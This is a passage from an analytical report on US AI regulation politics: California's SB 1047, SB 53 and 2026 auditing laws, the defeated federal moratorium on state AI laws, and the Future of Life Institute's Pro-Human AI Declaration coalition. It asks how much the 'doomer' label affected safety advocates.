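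Some of the bill's opponents used the label freely in magazines and newsletters. From the New World, a newsletter by the campaigner Brian Chau, reprints two examples. In the libertarian magazine Reason, Chau called AI safety a movement "heavily backed by billionaires like Sam Bankman-Fried and Dustin Moskovitz". In Pirate Wires, a technology publication, the policy analyst Dean Ball blamed the bill partly on effective altruists' "longstanding influence over Wiener", which he traced to their earlier work together on housing. He wrote that "doomers" led almost all the groups working on AI policy when ChatGPT appeared. He also mentioned CAIS's grants from Open Philanthropy and said CAIS and Dan Hendrycks had drafted the bill "in all but name".

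CAIS had been open about its role. The committee's analysis named CAIS's lobbying arm as a sponsor, and Ball quoted a CAIS lawyer, Nathan Calvin, as saying that CAIS set up the arm after policymakers, including Wiener, made inquiries. Opponents could therefore attack the tie, but they couldn't claim to have uncovered it, as they later claimed with Humans First.

Chau also accused the bill's supporters of recasting an attempt to slow AI research as a measure against bioterrorism. This was unfair, since the March text already put weapons of mass destruction first among the harms it covered. But the sponsors' language did change. In April, CAIS quoted to the committee its own 2023 statement, which called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. In August, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, called the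 bill "light touch" and never mentioned extinction. Calvin told KQED that people could support the bill without finding it plausible that an AI would wake up and kill everyone.

Companies and trade associations mostly argued about the rules themselves. The California Chamber of Commerce said in CalChamber (2024) that the federal government should handle AI safety. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI agreed and warned that companies would leave the state. Other opponents said the bill would make developers liable for what customers did with their models, hurt start-ups and help China. Liability particularly worried open-source developers, who let anyone copy and alter their models and can't recall the copies.

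The industry coalition wrongly objected that developers could not train a model without first showing it was safe, which they could not do without training it. The committee's staff pointed out that the bill only required a developer to determine whether it could rule out the dangers, and let it train under safeguards if it couldn't. But the staff agreed that much of the wording was too vague, and Wiener promised to work on it.

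Critics also invoked the doomer stereotype without using the word. Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, told the committee that the bill forced developers into "speculative fiction about imagined threats of machines run amok". The committee's staff rejected this, citing warnings from the field's leading scientists. In August Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, objected that the bill concentrated on hypothetical existential risks and neglected present harms such as discrimination and misinformation. AI ethics scholars had made the same complaint about the 2023 pause letter, so her objection need not have come from hostility to effective altruists.

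### The votes and the veto

The label may have put some legislators off, but the bill still passed both houses comfortably. The Senate first passed it on 21 May 2024 by 32 votes to 1. LegiScan's *Votes* shows only one other vote against it up to early July, in an Assembly committee. The Assembly passed the amended bill on 28 August by 48 to 16, and the Senate gave final approval the next day by 30 to 9. Opposition had clearly grown over the summer. The label may have contributed, but the companies had also lobbied more and the members of Congress had spoken out.

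That left the decision to Newsom, who vetoed the bill on 29 September. Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, regardless of whether the model was used in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems were developing. His message doesn't mention effective altruism or doomers. Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he rejected the view that there was no problem to solve.

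Newsom may have had reasons for the veto that he left out of his message, including the companies' importance to the state's economy. Senator Scott Wiener replied in a statement from his office that the message faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. Two weeks before the veto, at a technology conference in San Francisco, Newsom had expressed concern about a chilling effect on open-source developers and distinguished demonstrable risks from hypothetical ones. His remarks may reflect months of hearing that the bill's backers dealt in science fiction. But a governor who had never heard of EA could have said the same, because no model of the size the bill covered had yet been released, let alone caused a disaster.

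Newsom's treatment of SAG-AFTRA is better evidence, because the union did not share the sponsors' reputation. He was on good terms with the actors' union and had gone to its headquarters that month to sign its two bills on digital replicas of performers, but he still refused its request on SB 1047. The SEIU and NOW also failed to persuade him, and NOW's *Gov. Newsom Fails to Protect Women* accused him of siding with the technology companies. Perhaps these groups joined too late to change how he saw the bill, but none of them appears to have left because of CAIS or its donors.

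An AI bill from the ethics side of the field failed in the same session. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democratic Assembly member, had proposed banning discriminatory AI in housing, finance, insurance and health care. She withdrew the bill after the Senate Appropriations Committee narrowed it to employment. KQED reported that Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had lobbied on both bills, and that OpenAI hired its first Sacramento lobbyist that spring. Discrimination is the kind of present harm that critics accuse doomers of ignoring, yet Bauer-Kahan's bill did not even reach the governor. The companies' opposition could evidently defeat a bill that did not carry the EA label.

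### SB 53 and the expert report

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that he had recruited experts to advise the state on AI. They included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley, according to California Compute. Li, Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's supreme court, published their report in June 2025. They recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, that the state collect reports of dangerous incidents and protect whistleblowers, and that outsiders check companies' claims. They endorsed no particular bill, but they took catastrophic risks seriously and wrote that the evidence for some of these risks had grown since their draft came out in March.

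Wiener had introduced SB 53 that January as a modest bill on whistleblowers and the public computing cluster, and he added the transparency requirements after the report. According to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, the law makes certain developers publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state. It neither requires them to be able to shut a model down nor forbids them from releasing a dangerous one. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, a tenth of what SB 1047's March draft would have allowed for a first violation on a $100 million model. Wiener also removed a proposed requirement for outside audits before the final vote.

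Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored both bills. For the new one, the Secure AI Project, a recently founded nonprofit, replaced the CAIS Action Fund as the third sponsor. One of the project's founders had worked at CAIS, and anyone who checked could have found that out, so the switch may not have been an attempt to distance the bill from CAIS. The name changed from the "Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act" to the "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act", but the text still referred to "catastrophic risk", an idea that critics associate with doomers.

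Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025. It said that it would prefer a federal law but that AI would keep advancing in the meantime, and that the bill would require practices leading developers already followed. OpenAI did not endorse the bill, and asked Newsom to treat companies that followed federal or European rules as complying with the state's. The California Chamber of Commerce stayed opposed. The Senate's final vote was 29 to 8, almost the same as for SB 1047, and Newsom signed the bill on 29 September, exactly a year after he vetoed its predecessor.

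Ball's opinion changed along with the bill's content. He had written the attack on Wiener and the doomers in 2024, and had since worked on AI policy in the Trump White House. In September 2025 he praised SB 53's drafters for respecting technical reality and showing some restraint. Wiener wrote both bills, and two of the three sponsors were the same, so Ball probably objected to the earlier bill largely because of what it required.

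Newsom's decision to sign SB 53 is hard to explain by the reasons he gave for vetoing SB 1047 in 2024. Like SB 1047, SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It therefore leaves out the smaller, specialised models that he had criticised SB 1047 for omitting. It also takes no more account of where a model is used. He may have minded this less in a law that mostly requires disclosure, or the threshold may never have been his main reason for the veto.

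### The auditing laws of 2026

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed Democratic senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 and Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405. The laws define an AI audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a developer needs to comply with state law. AB 1405 requires anyone who sells such audits to register with the state from 2029. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or take on a client in which they have a financial interest that could affect their judgement. SB 813 creates a voluntary higher tier of state-approved "independent verification organizations".

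Neither law requires AI companies to hire an auditor, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains. But a company that hires one may reduce its legal liability if its AI later causes harm. This gives developers a reason to support the scheme, and SB 1047 gave them no such reason. OpenAI backed both bills and called for mandatory national safety rules, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Anthropic also backed them. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because it thought California was setting its own standards before national and international ones were ready. The California Chamber of Commerce had made a similar argument in 2024, but this time it did not persuade Newsom.

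Some of the arguments for the bills were also old. In 2024 the Future of Life Institute told the Senate Judiciary Committee that technology companies "should not be grading their own homework" and that SB 1047 should require independent audits. Bauer-Kahan used the same homework metaphor when Newsom signed her bill. On 18 September Newsom went further with an executive order that brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year. The order also raised the possibility of stationing verifiers inside the leading AI companies and of a "kill switch" that the government would verify. Two years earlier, Newsom had vetoed a bill with a shutdown requirement.

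### Comparing the four bills

| Bill | Main demand | Author; sponsors | Unions | Companies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024) | Safety protocols, tests, ability to shut models down, large penalties | Wiener; CAIS Action Fund, Economic Security California Action, Encode Justice | Iron Workers from the start; SEIU and SAG-AFTRA by September | Google, Meta and OpenAI against; Anthropic cautiously favourable after amendments | Passed 48–16 and 30–9; vetoed |
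| SB 53 (2025) | Published safety frameworks, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Wiener; Encode, Economic Security California Action, Secure AI Project | No prominent campaign | Anthropic for; OpenAI did not endorse | Final Senate vote 29–8; signed |
| SB 813 (2026) | State approval for independent verifiers, which companies may choose to use | McNerney; Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes such verification | No prominent campaign | OpenAI and Anthropic for; Business Software Alliance against | Signed |
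| AB 1405 (2026) | Registration and independence rules for AI auditors | Bauer-Kahan | No prominent campaign | OpenAI and Anthropic for; Business Software Alliance against | Signed |

The bills differ most clearly in what they demanded of developers. SB 1047 could have stopped a company from releasing a model, SB 53 requires companies to publish information, and the 2026 laws regulate their auditors. Opposition from the largest companies weakened over the same period, partly because each bill required less of them. Union support doesn't match the results, since the best-known unions campaigned for SB 1047, which failed.

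Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 also had the expert report behind it. Newsom had chosen the report's authors, so it may have worked like the party cues in Cohen's experiments and weakened the subject's association with the doomer stereotype. But the report also supplied the evidence he had asked for and proposed milder rules, and either could have been enough to win his signature.

Federal politics had also changed since 2024, when Newsom cited the federal government's new AI Safety Institute in his veto message. By September 2025 the Trump administration had renamed the institute and was hostile to most AI regulation, and Congress had considered blocking state AI laws. Newsom, a Democrat with national ambitions, therefore had more reason to sign an AI law than he had a year earlier, regardless of who sponsored it.

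CAIS left the list of sponsors at the same time as the penalties shrank, the report appeared and Anthropic endorsed the bill, so the effect of its departure can't be separated from the effects of those changes. Isolating it would require Newsom's decision on SB 1047's text without CAIS as a sponsor, or on SB 53's text with it, in the same political conditions. He made neither decision, and four bills with one decision-maker are too few to estimate the effect statistically.

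Newsom's record on a union bill suggests that he might have acted much the same way without the label. In October 2025 he vetoed SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which would have limited employers' use of automated systems to discipline and dismiss workers. The state's labour federation had sponsored the bill, and EA played no part in the dispute. The federation sponsored a new version, SB 947, the following year. The California Chamber of Commerce again led the opposition, complaining of broad definitions and undefined standards, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. Newsom signed SB 947 on 30 September 2026, the last day he could.

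## The fight over federal pre-emption of state AI laws

Three months before Newsom signed SB 53, Congress came close to using federal pre-emption to stop every state from enforcing a law like it. Federal pre-emption bars US states from making or enforcing their own laws on a subject. AI safety groups helped defeat the plan in July 2025 as part of a coalition, most of whose members had joined to protect children, artists or states' rights.

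### The moratorium and its opponents

In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into the One Big Beautiful Bill, the budget bill containing much of President Trump's programme. The House passed the bill 215 to 214. The R Street Institute, a right-leaning think tank, had proposed such a moratorium the year before, and Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, adopted the idea. Supporters said that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies and help China. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws*, most companies left the lobbying to trade associations, while David Sacks and his White House colleague Michael Kratsios praised the idea in public and in private. The plan contained no federal rules to replace the state ones, an omission that Obsolete's *Inside Tech's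 Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* calls unprecedented.

Child-safety groups were among the first to organise against pre-emption. On 21 May Common Sense Media (2025), which advises parents on media and technology, announced a letter from 77 groups. Encode AI (2025) reported that the number had passed 140 by 28 June. Encode, a sponsor of both SB 1047 and SB 53, helped to lead both letters. Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which lobbies for AI safeguards, were also among the first four signatories of another letter, but Common Sense Media was listed first and the text was about families. The signatories accused the Senate of stripping protections from "children, creators, and Americans from all backgrounds".

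State officials opposed the moratorium, which would have limited their own powers. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now* lists 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and legislators from all 50 states as opponents. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, told Woolf in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* that her legislature had just passed a law protecting children from AI and would not meet again for two years. Labour unions also opposed the moratorium, as did evangelical groups, according to Public Citizen's *Bipartisan Opposition to Cruz's AI Moratorium Gains Momentum*. The United Church of Christ and the Writers Guild East issued statements against the final version.

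Cruz accidentally gave advocates another argument. Senate rules only allow provisions in a budget bill if they affect the budget, so he made the pause a condition of federal grants. The new money for AI was $500 million, but advocates warned that states that regulated AI could also lose their share of a $42 billion broadband programme, according to Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025). A Republican senator with no opinion on AI could still object to putting a state's broadband money at risk.

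### Blackburn's reversal

Most of the Senate's 47 Democrats opposed the moratorium, so its opponents needed about four of the 53 Republicans, as The Texas Tribune's *Ted Cruz wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2025) explained days before the vote. Josh Hawley of Missouri and Rand Paul of Kentucky already opposed it. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was the most vocal Republican critic. TIME (2025) lists children's online safety and protecting Nashville's musicians among her main causes. Her state had passed the ELVIS Act, which protects performers against AI imitations of their voices.

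On Sunday 29 June Blackburn and Cruz agreed to a deal under which the pause would last five years and exempt laws on child safety and on people's names, voices and likenesses. That evening Arnold and Bullock (2025), of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), published an analysis arguing that the exemption seemed not to work, because it covered only laws that put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. A law against AI imitations of singers falls almost entirely on AI companies, so a court could easily find its burden disproportionate and apply the pause to it. R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* defended the deal, saying that the new language only added examples to an existing exemption for laws of general application.

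Advocacy groups sent LawAI's analysis to the Senate leadership on Monday. ARI said in a statement that the pause would still cover many child-safety laws and "even the ELVIS Act". The Senate Commerce Committee reprinted the statement in *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*.

The same morning Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer with access to Trump's staff, called Steve Bannon and asked for an hour of his "War Room" programme. Nguyen's *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium* reconstructs the day from interviews. The two men and their guests attacked "AI amnesty" on air for hours, and Davis claims that 3,000 listeners contacted their senators 9,000 times. Bannon phoned Blackburn and told her that his audience would support her if she withdrew from the deal. Davis asked officials around Trump to keep the president quiet. At 8 p.m. Blackburn announced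 that she could not accept the deal, and an hour later she filed an amendment to remove the moratorium, with the Democrat Maria Cantwell as co-sponsor. Susan Collins of Maine then signed on, which gave the amendment a likely majority.

The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban on state AI regulation from the bill after 4 a.m. on 1 July (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). The margin exaggerates the opposition, since Cruz himself voted for removal and most of his colleagues gave up on the ban only when they saw that they didn't have the votes and that Trump wasn't going to speak. Cruz said the deal would have "passed easily" if Blackburn had kept to it.

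Accounts differ on who changed Blackburn's mind. Republican staffers and technology lobbyists told Nguyen that Bannon and Davis were entirely responsible. Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute said it had gone "basically" as the two men described. But Blackburn's office disputed that Bannon had persuaded her, and both men had an interest in claiming credit. She cited "problems with the language", an objection LawAI also raised. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* argues that she might not have changed her position without Encode, ARI and LawAI. Transformer's funding gives it a reason to credit such groups, but the rest of the article plays down their success.

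LawAI's argument and conservative support were probably both necessary. LawAI showed Blackburn that the deal failed on her own issues, and Bannon and Davis made it politically safe for a Republican to abandon an agreement that Trump, by Cruz's account, had called "terrific". Safety groups supplied the legal argument and much of the organising, but the only people named in published accounts as phoning her that day are conservatives.

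### Whether supporters used the EA label

According to WCCB Charlotte's *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states*, Cruz blamed the moratorium's defeat on China, Newsom, a teachers' union leader, "transgender groups" and left-wingers who wanted "woke AI". He did not mention effective altruists or the Republican governors, whose letter had endorsed Trump's "vision of American AI dominance" while rejecting the moratorium. The governors' leader, Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, had been Trump's press secretary.

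Cruz could have used the EA label against LawAI, whose analysis had just helped to undo his deal. LawAI began as the Legal Priorities Project, a research group with longtermist founders. Cruz may not have known this, or he may have thought that few conservatives would care, since so few Americans knew what EA was. The July vote barely tested whether the label mattered, because the moratorium's leading supporters in the Senate don't seem to have used it.

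In November Sacks and Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, led an attempt to put pre-emption into the annual defence bill, which Congress always passes. They wanted to head off laws in New York and California, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025). Sacks made his "Doomer Industrial Complex" charge the same month. Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, traces the charge to the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had listed hundreds of groups and estimated that a few EA-linked donors had spent over $1 billion on AI risk. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, also linked some state AI policies to nonprofits with EA ties.

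Congress left pre-emption out of the defence bill anyway. Sacks's post was about public opinion and the defence bill was a separate campaign, so the defeat doesn't prove that legislators heard the charge and dismissed it. But the charge was obviously weak against this coalition, which included people who would have stayed in it even if every EA-funded group had withdrawn. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about EA, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the dangers the billionaires talk about. EA grants could explain why LawAI had lawyers to read the text on a Sunday night, but not why bereaved parents and 17 Republican governors had written to the Senate.

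### The executive order and its successors

After the administration failed twice in Congress, Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order told the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" was challenging state AI laws, and it denied states with "onerous" AI laws some of their broadband money. Sacks had much more influence in the White House than in the Senate, where he had needed the votes of people like Blackburn.

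An executive order can't repeal a state law, as Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, pointed out at the time, but it can make the law expensive to defend. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued over Colorado's AI Act. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the act with a milder law. In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that federal rules already overrode parts of laws like Colorado's original one.

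The White House also pressured state lawmakers directly, telling the Republican leader of Utah's senate in February 2026 that it was "categorically opposed" to an AI bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative. The bill would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans, report incidents and write child-protection plans for popular chatbots. It had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia then challenged a sitting state senator in the June primary and won with 69.5 per cent of the vote.

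Bannon called the struggle among conservatives over AI "by far the most brutal fight in Washington" in an interview for *Inside 'the Most Brutal Fight in Washington'* (Mitchell, 2026). Proposals in Congress became narrower. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft that would have suspended state laws for three years (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). An AI safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about "dangers of advanced AI" (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Later that month 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against a three-year freeze.

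Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July as part of wider talks on a federal safety bill. It applies to developers that train models above 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as SB 53. Section 9(b) would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. On 19 November, after Democrats had won both houses of Congress, Trahan proposed changing this to "floor preemption", which would let stricter state laws stand. She had not released the full text by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). No federal statute had overridden the states' AI laws by then.

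### Safety groups as junior partners

Blackburn had been willing to accept a moratorium as long as it spared children and artists, and she turned against it only when she learned that it might not. Many of the other opponents also cared about harms that were already happening. Transformer's editor therefore called the July vote a victory for "anti-tech groups" more than for AI safety, and bet that a moratorium on SB 1047-style rules alone would have passed. On this view, safety advocates win when they are junior partners to a more powerful group on that group's issue, and lose when their interests diverge.

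The FRONTIER Act comes close to the case he imagined. SB 53 and California's auditing laws deal with the three areas in section 9(b), while the bill's exemptions preserve state protections for minors, rules for companies and people who use AI, and laws of general application. A child-safety group could accept that bargain without giving up much. Even Fiefia, who plans to reintroduce his own safety bill, told a panel on 1 December that states should keep children's safety, deepfakes and fraud while the federal government handles catastrophic risks that cross state lines (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). But unlike the 2025 moratorium, the act would replace the state rules with federal ones. A safety group might reasonably prefer a decent national law to a strict one in California. The act has not passed either, so the editor's bet remains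 unsettled.

Another objection is that junior partners win only defensive votes. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, says in the institute's *Why the AI moratorium's defeat may signal a new political era*, "It's easy for all of us to agree on what we don't want." Senate procedure widens the gap between blocking a measure and passing one. Removing the moratorium from a budget bill took 51 votes. An ordinary federal AI law usually needs 60 votes in the Senate, a majority in the House and the president's signature. The coalition's members would also first have to agree on what to put in it.

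By April 2026 Blackburn had a federal bill of her own, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. Her office's *Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* lists Encode, ARI, the Alliance for Secure AI and the AI Policy Network among its supporters, along with Davis's organisation, the Authors Guild and Concerned Women for America. The coalition therefore lasted beyond the vote, with Blackburn's priorities still prominent. The Daily Signal reports that her bill makes chatbot developers responsible for their products' safety, whereas the White House would leave that to parents. Her office's *Blackburn Unveils National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds quarterly reports on jobs lost to AI and makes data centres pay for their own power and water.

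Such combinations do not guarantee success. In Utah, a conservative state, Fiefia combined child protection and frontier safety in one bill, and the White House still helped to stop it.

The defensive win was nevertheless worth more to safety advocates than Kak's remark suggests. Under the moratorium, California could have enforced SB 53 only by putting federal money at risk. Others led the fight in Congress that kept the state free to act. But safety groups led in Sacramento, where Encode was a sponsor of the bill, and they later got their own rules there.

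## Unions, churches and populists: the Pro-Human AI Declaration

Unions, churches, parents' groups and conservative broadcasters all opposed the 2025 moratorium, but they had not agreed on what they wanted instead. Over the following months, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) tried to get the same kinds of people to do so. FLI was a risky host because it had organised the 2023 letter asking for a pause in AI training, and TAG24's *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI* reports that critics in Silicon Valley and the White House describe its work as "AI doomerism". FLI tried to weaken that label by building a broad coalition.

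### The superintelligence statement of October 2025

FLI started with well-known individuals. In October 2025 it published a short statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at almost every mental task. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that the work could be done safely and "strong public buy-in". The signatories included five Nobel laureates, Prince Harry and Meghan Markle, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. CNA's *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban* gave most prominence to the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, and described their support as a possible sign of unease on the populist right. Paolo Benanti, the Pope's adviser on AI, also signed, as did Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader and one of Trump's earliest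 supporters.

FLI released a poll alongside the statement. Thirty per cent of American adults thought superhuman AI should never be developed, and another 34 per cent would allow it only after confirmation that people could control it and make it safe. A majority called the risks of extinction and loss of control a "very good reason" not to build it, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. The article discloses that FLI funds Transformer's publisher.

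These people risked little by signing. Bannon's signature didn't commit his listeners or the Republican Party to anything, and the celebrities had no members to consult. A union president who signs for the union has to defend the decision to its dues-paying members, so support from organisations would be better evidence that the label was not keeping allies away.

### The New Orleans meeting

About 90 people met at a Marriott hotel in New Orleans in January 2026. Nguyen (2026) reports in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* that Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and co-founder of FLI, invited the participants she interviewed. None of the guests knew who else was coming until they walked into the room. They included church leaders, union representatives, Trump supporters and the progressives who had drafted Bernie Sanders to run for president.

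Whatever FLI's reason for the secrecy, it prevented invitees from staying away because of who else was coming. A union that knew Bannon's colleagues would be there might have refused to attend, or its allies might have pressed it to refuse. The meeting's rules also stopped participants from revealing who had said what.

FLI deliberately left out the AI industry. In 2017 it had brought researchers and executives together at Asilomar, California, to write 23 principles for AI, which Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed. Emilia Javorsky, who directs FLI's Futures Program, told Nguyen that companies' size and money tended to let their interests dominate such events. Leaving the companies out also weakened the ethics scholars' old suspicion that talk of extinction serves the AI companies.

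AI safety groups, on the other hand, were well represented. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a Future of Life Institute (FLI) web page for the meeting, gives the dates as 26–28 January and includes participants' biographies. The participants include three people from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), the head of PauseAI's American branch and a dozen of FLI's own staff. They also include two researchers from the conservative Heritage Foundation, an analyst from the American Civil Liberties Union and an official of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints. FLI wrote the preamble and employed a moral theologian as its liaison with churches and an organiser to reach unions.

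FLI had a larger role than the other members because it had invited the guests and drafted part of the text. But it put its name on the declaration, so opponents could not later expose its role the way critics had exposed CAIS's role in Humans First.

According to FLI's press release of 4 March, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), participants developed the principles in several workshops and ratified them in New Orleans. Even the least popular principle was approved by 94 per cent of attendees. The high approval is less surprising given that FLI had chosen the guests, and a principle that divided them would probably have been dropped during drafting.

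As published, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) contains 33 principles under five themes. Some news reports counted 34, probably because a draft listed the principle on honesty about AI systems' capabilities under two themes.

| Theme | Principles | Examples | Allies with an obvious interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping humans in charge | 7 | Off-switches; no superintelligence without scientific consensus and public support | AI safety groups |
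| Avoiding concentration of power | 6 | No AI monopolies; no bailouts; shared prosperity | Unions, progressives, populists |
| Protecting the human experience | 7 | Tests of chatbots for effects on mental health; labels on AI-generated content | Parents, churches |
| Human agency and liberty | 6 | No legal personhood for AI; privacy; freedom of religious practice | Churches, civil liberties groups |
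| Responsibility and accountability for AI companies | 7 | Liability for developers; criminal penalties for some executives | All of these |

The declaration keeps the October 2025 demand, with both its conditions, as one of its 33 principles. The introduction to the October statement mentioned human extinction, but the declaration never uses the word "extinction". It comes closest in its principles on "catastrophic harm" and on keeping AI away from weapons of mass destruction.

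The organisations that signed included the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Progressive Democrats of America, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and the Congress of Christian Leaders. Bannon, Beck and Rice signed again, alongside the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and Walter Kim of the National Association of Evangelicals. According to the declaration's website, 908 individuals and 313 organisations have signed. One of the individuals was Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, although the industry had been excluded from the drafting.

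FLI first told reporters that the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, had signed the declaration. It then clarified that the signatory was the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a separate body. The federation represents about 15 million workers, so its endorsement would have carried far more weight.

The Tech Institute also qualified its support in its own statement. It endorsed "the spirit" of the principles but wanted work at the centre of any debate about AI. It added eight priorities, including collective bargaining, copyright and a voice for workers in AI research. It also warned against accepting that AI adoption is inevitable and asked people to recognise the technology's limitations. FLI worries mainly about how capable AI will become, so the two organisations want restrictions partly for opposite reasons.

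### Why the allies joined

Unions had already been fighting over AI in the workplace. In Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*, Brian Merchant, a journalist who covers labour and technology, said that many in the labour movement regard AI as the latest form of automation or surveillance. He said Sanders's comments about existential risk were "alienating among certain people on the labor left". Some on the left think AI companies exaggerate how fast the technology is improving, so warnings about superintelligence sound to them like advertising.

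Randi Weingarten, the AFT's president, missed the New Orleans meeting but helped to draft the declaration. She told Nguyen that FLI's outlook resembled her union's own guardrails for AI in schools, and that the two had been "on parallel tracks" without knowing it. She also had a tactical reason, because the AFT could put only limited pressure on legislators by itself and she thought they would be more nervous about several unions, religious organisations and some conservatives acting together. This is roughly what one would expect from Hojnacki's research on interest groups, since a strong opponent makes an alliance more valuable.

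The parents who joined included Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after interacting with a chatbot, and Joann Bogard, whose 15-year-old son died in 2019 after trying a choking game that had spread on social media. Both are listed among the participants in New Orleans. Garcia later told Curi (2026), in *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI*, that parents would not accept a bad AI law in exchange for a good law on children's online safety.

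Religious conservatives objected to replacing or redesigning human beings. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies accused Silicon Valley and the federal government of a "transhumanist project to supplant the human person and our families". Mickle's *From Indiana to Idaho, a Backlash Against A.I. Gathers Momentum* reports that Michael Grayston, an evangelical pastor in Austin, Texas, became concerned when an AI companion nearly destroyed a friend's marriage. He then hosted a discussion at his church with the leader of the Alliance for Secure AI Action, which has some donors with EA ties. He went on to speak at other churches and said he wanted "common-sense regulation".

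For progressives the main issue was corporate power. In November 2025 Sanders told an audience at Georgetown University that the struggle over AI was about "who controls it and who benefits from it" (The Georgetown Voice, *Do you think that is what Mr. Musk and Mr. Bezos had*, 2025). Alan Minsky of the Progressive Democrats of America complained to Nguyen about inequality and the psychological effects of life online, though he also said that Altman and Musk were no longer troubled by the existential threat.

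Few of these allies gave extinction as their reason for joining. The *Philadelphia Inquirer* noted that the movement's new supporters did not necessarily share its most extreme fears. The clearest exceptions among the signatories were scientists such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who had warned of extinction for years. Sanders moved closer to their view in early 2026. In February he met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence would kill everyone, and a month later he said that AI would affect "even our very survival as human beings".

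The doomer label seems to have meant little to many people who joined the wider backlash against AI. Sandy Bahr, who directs an Arizona chapter of the Sierra Club, an environmental group, told Mickle she had been called many things, "but doomers is a new one". Few Americans could have explained effective altruism in 2025, so it is unsurprising that a pastor or a local campaigner would accept help without asking about the donors. National union leaders have staff who can check who the donors are, and several unions still signed the declaration.

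### What unions and environmentalists learned about alliances

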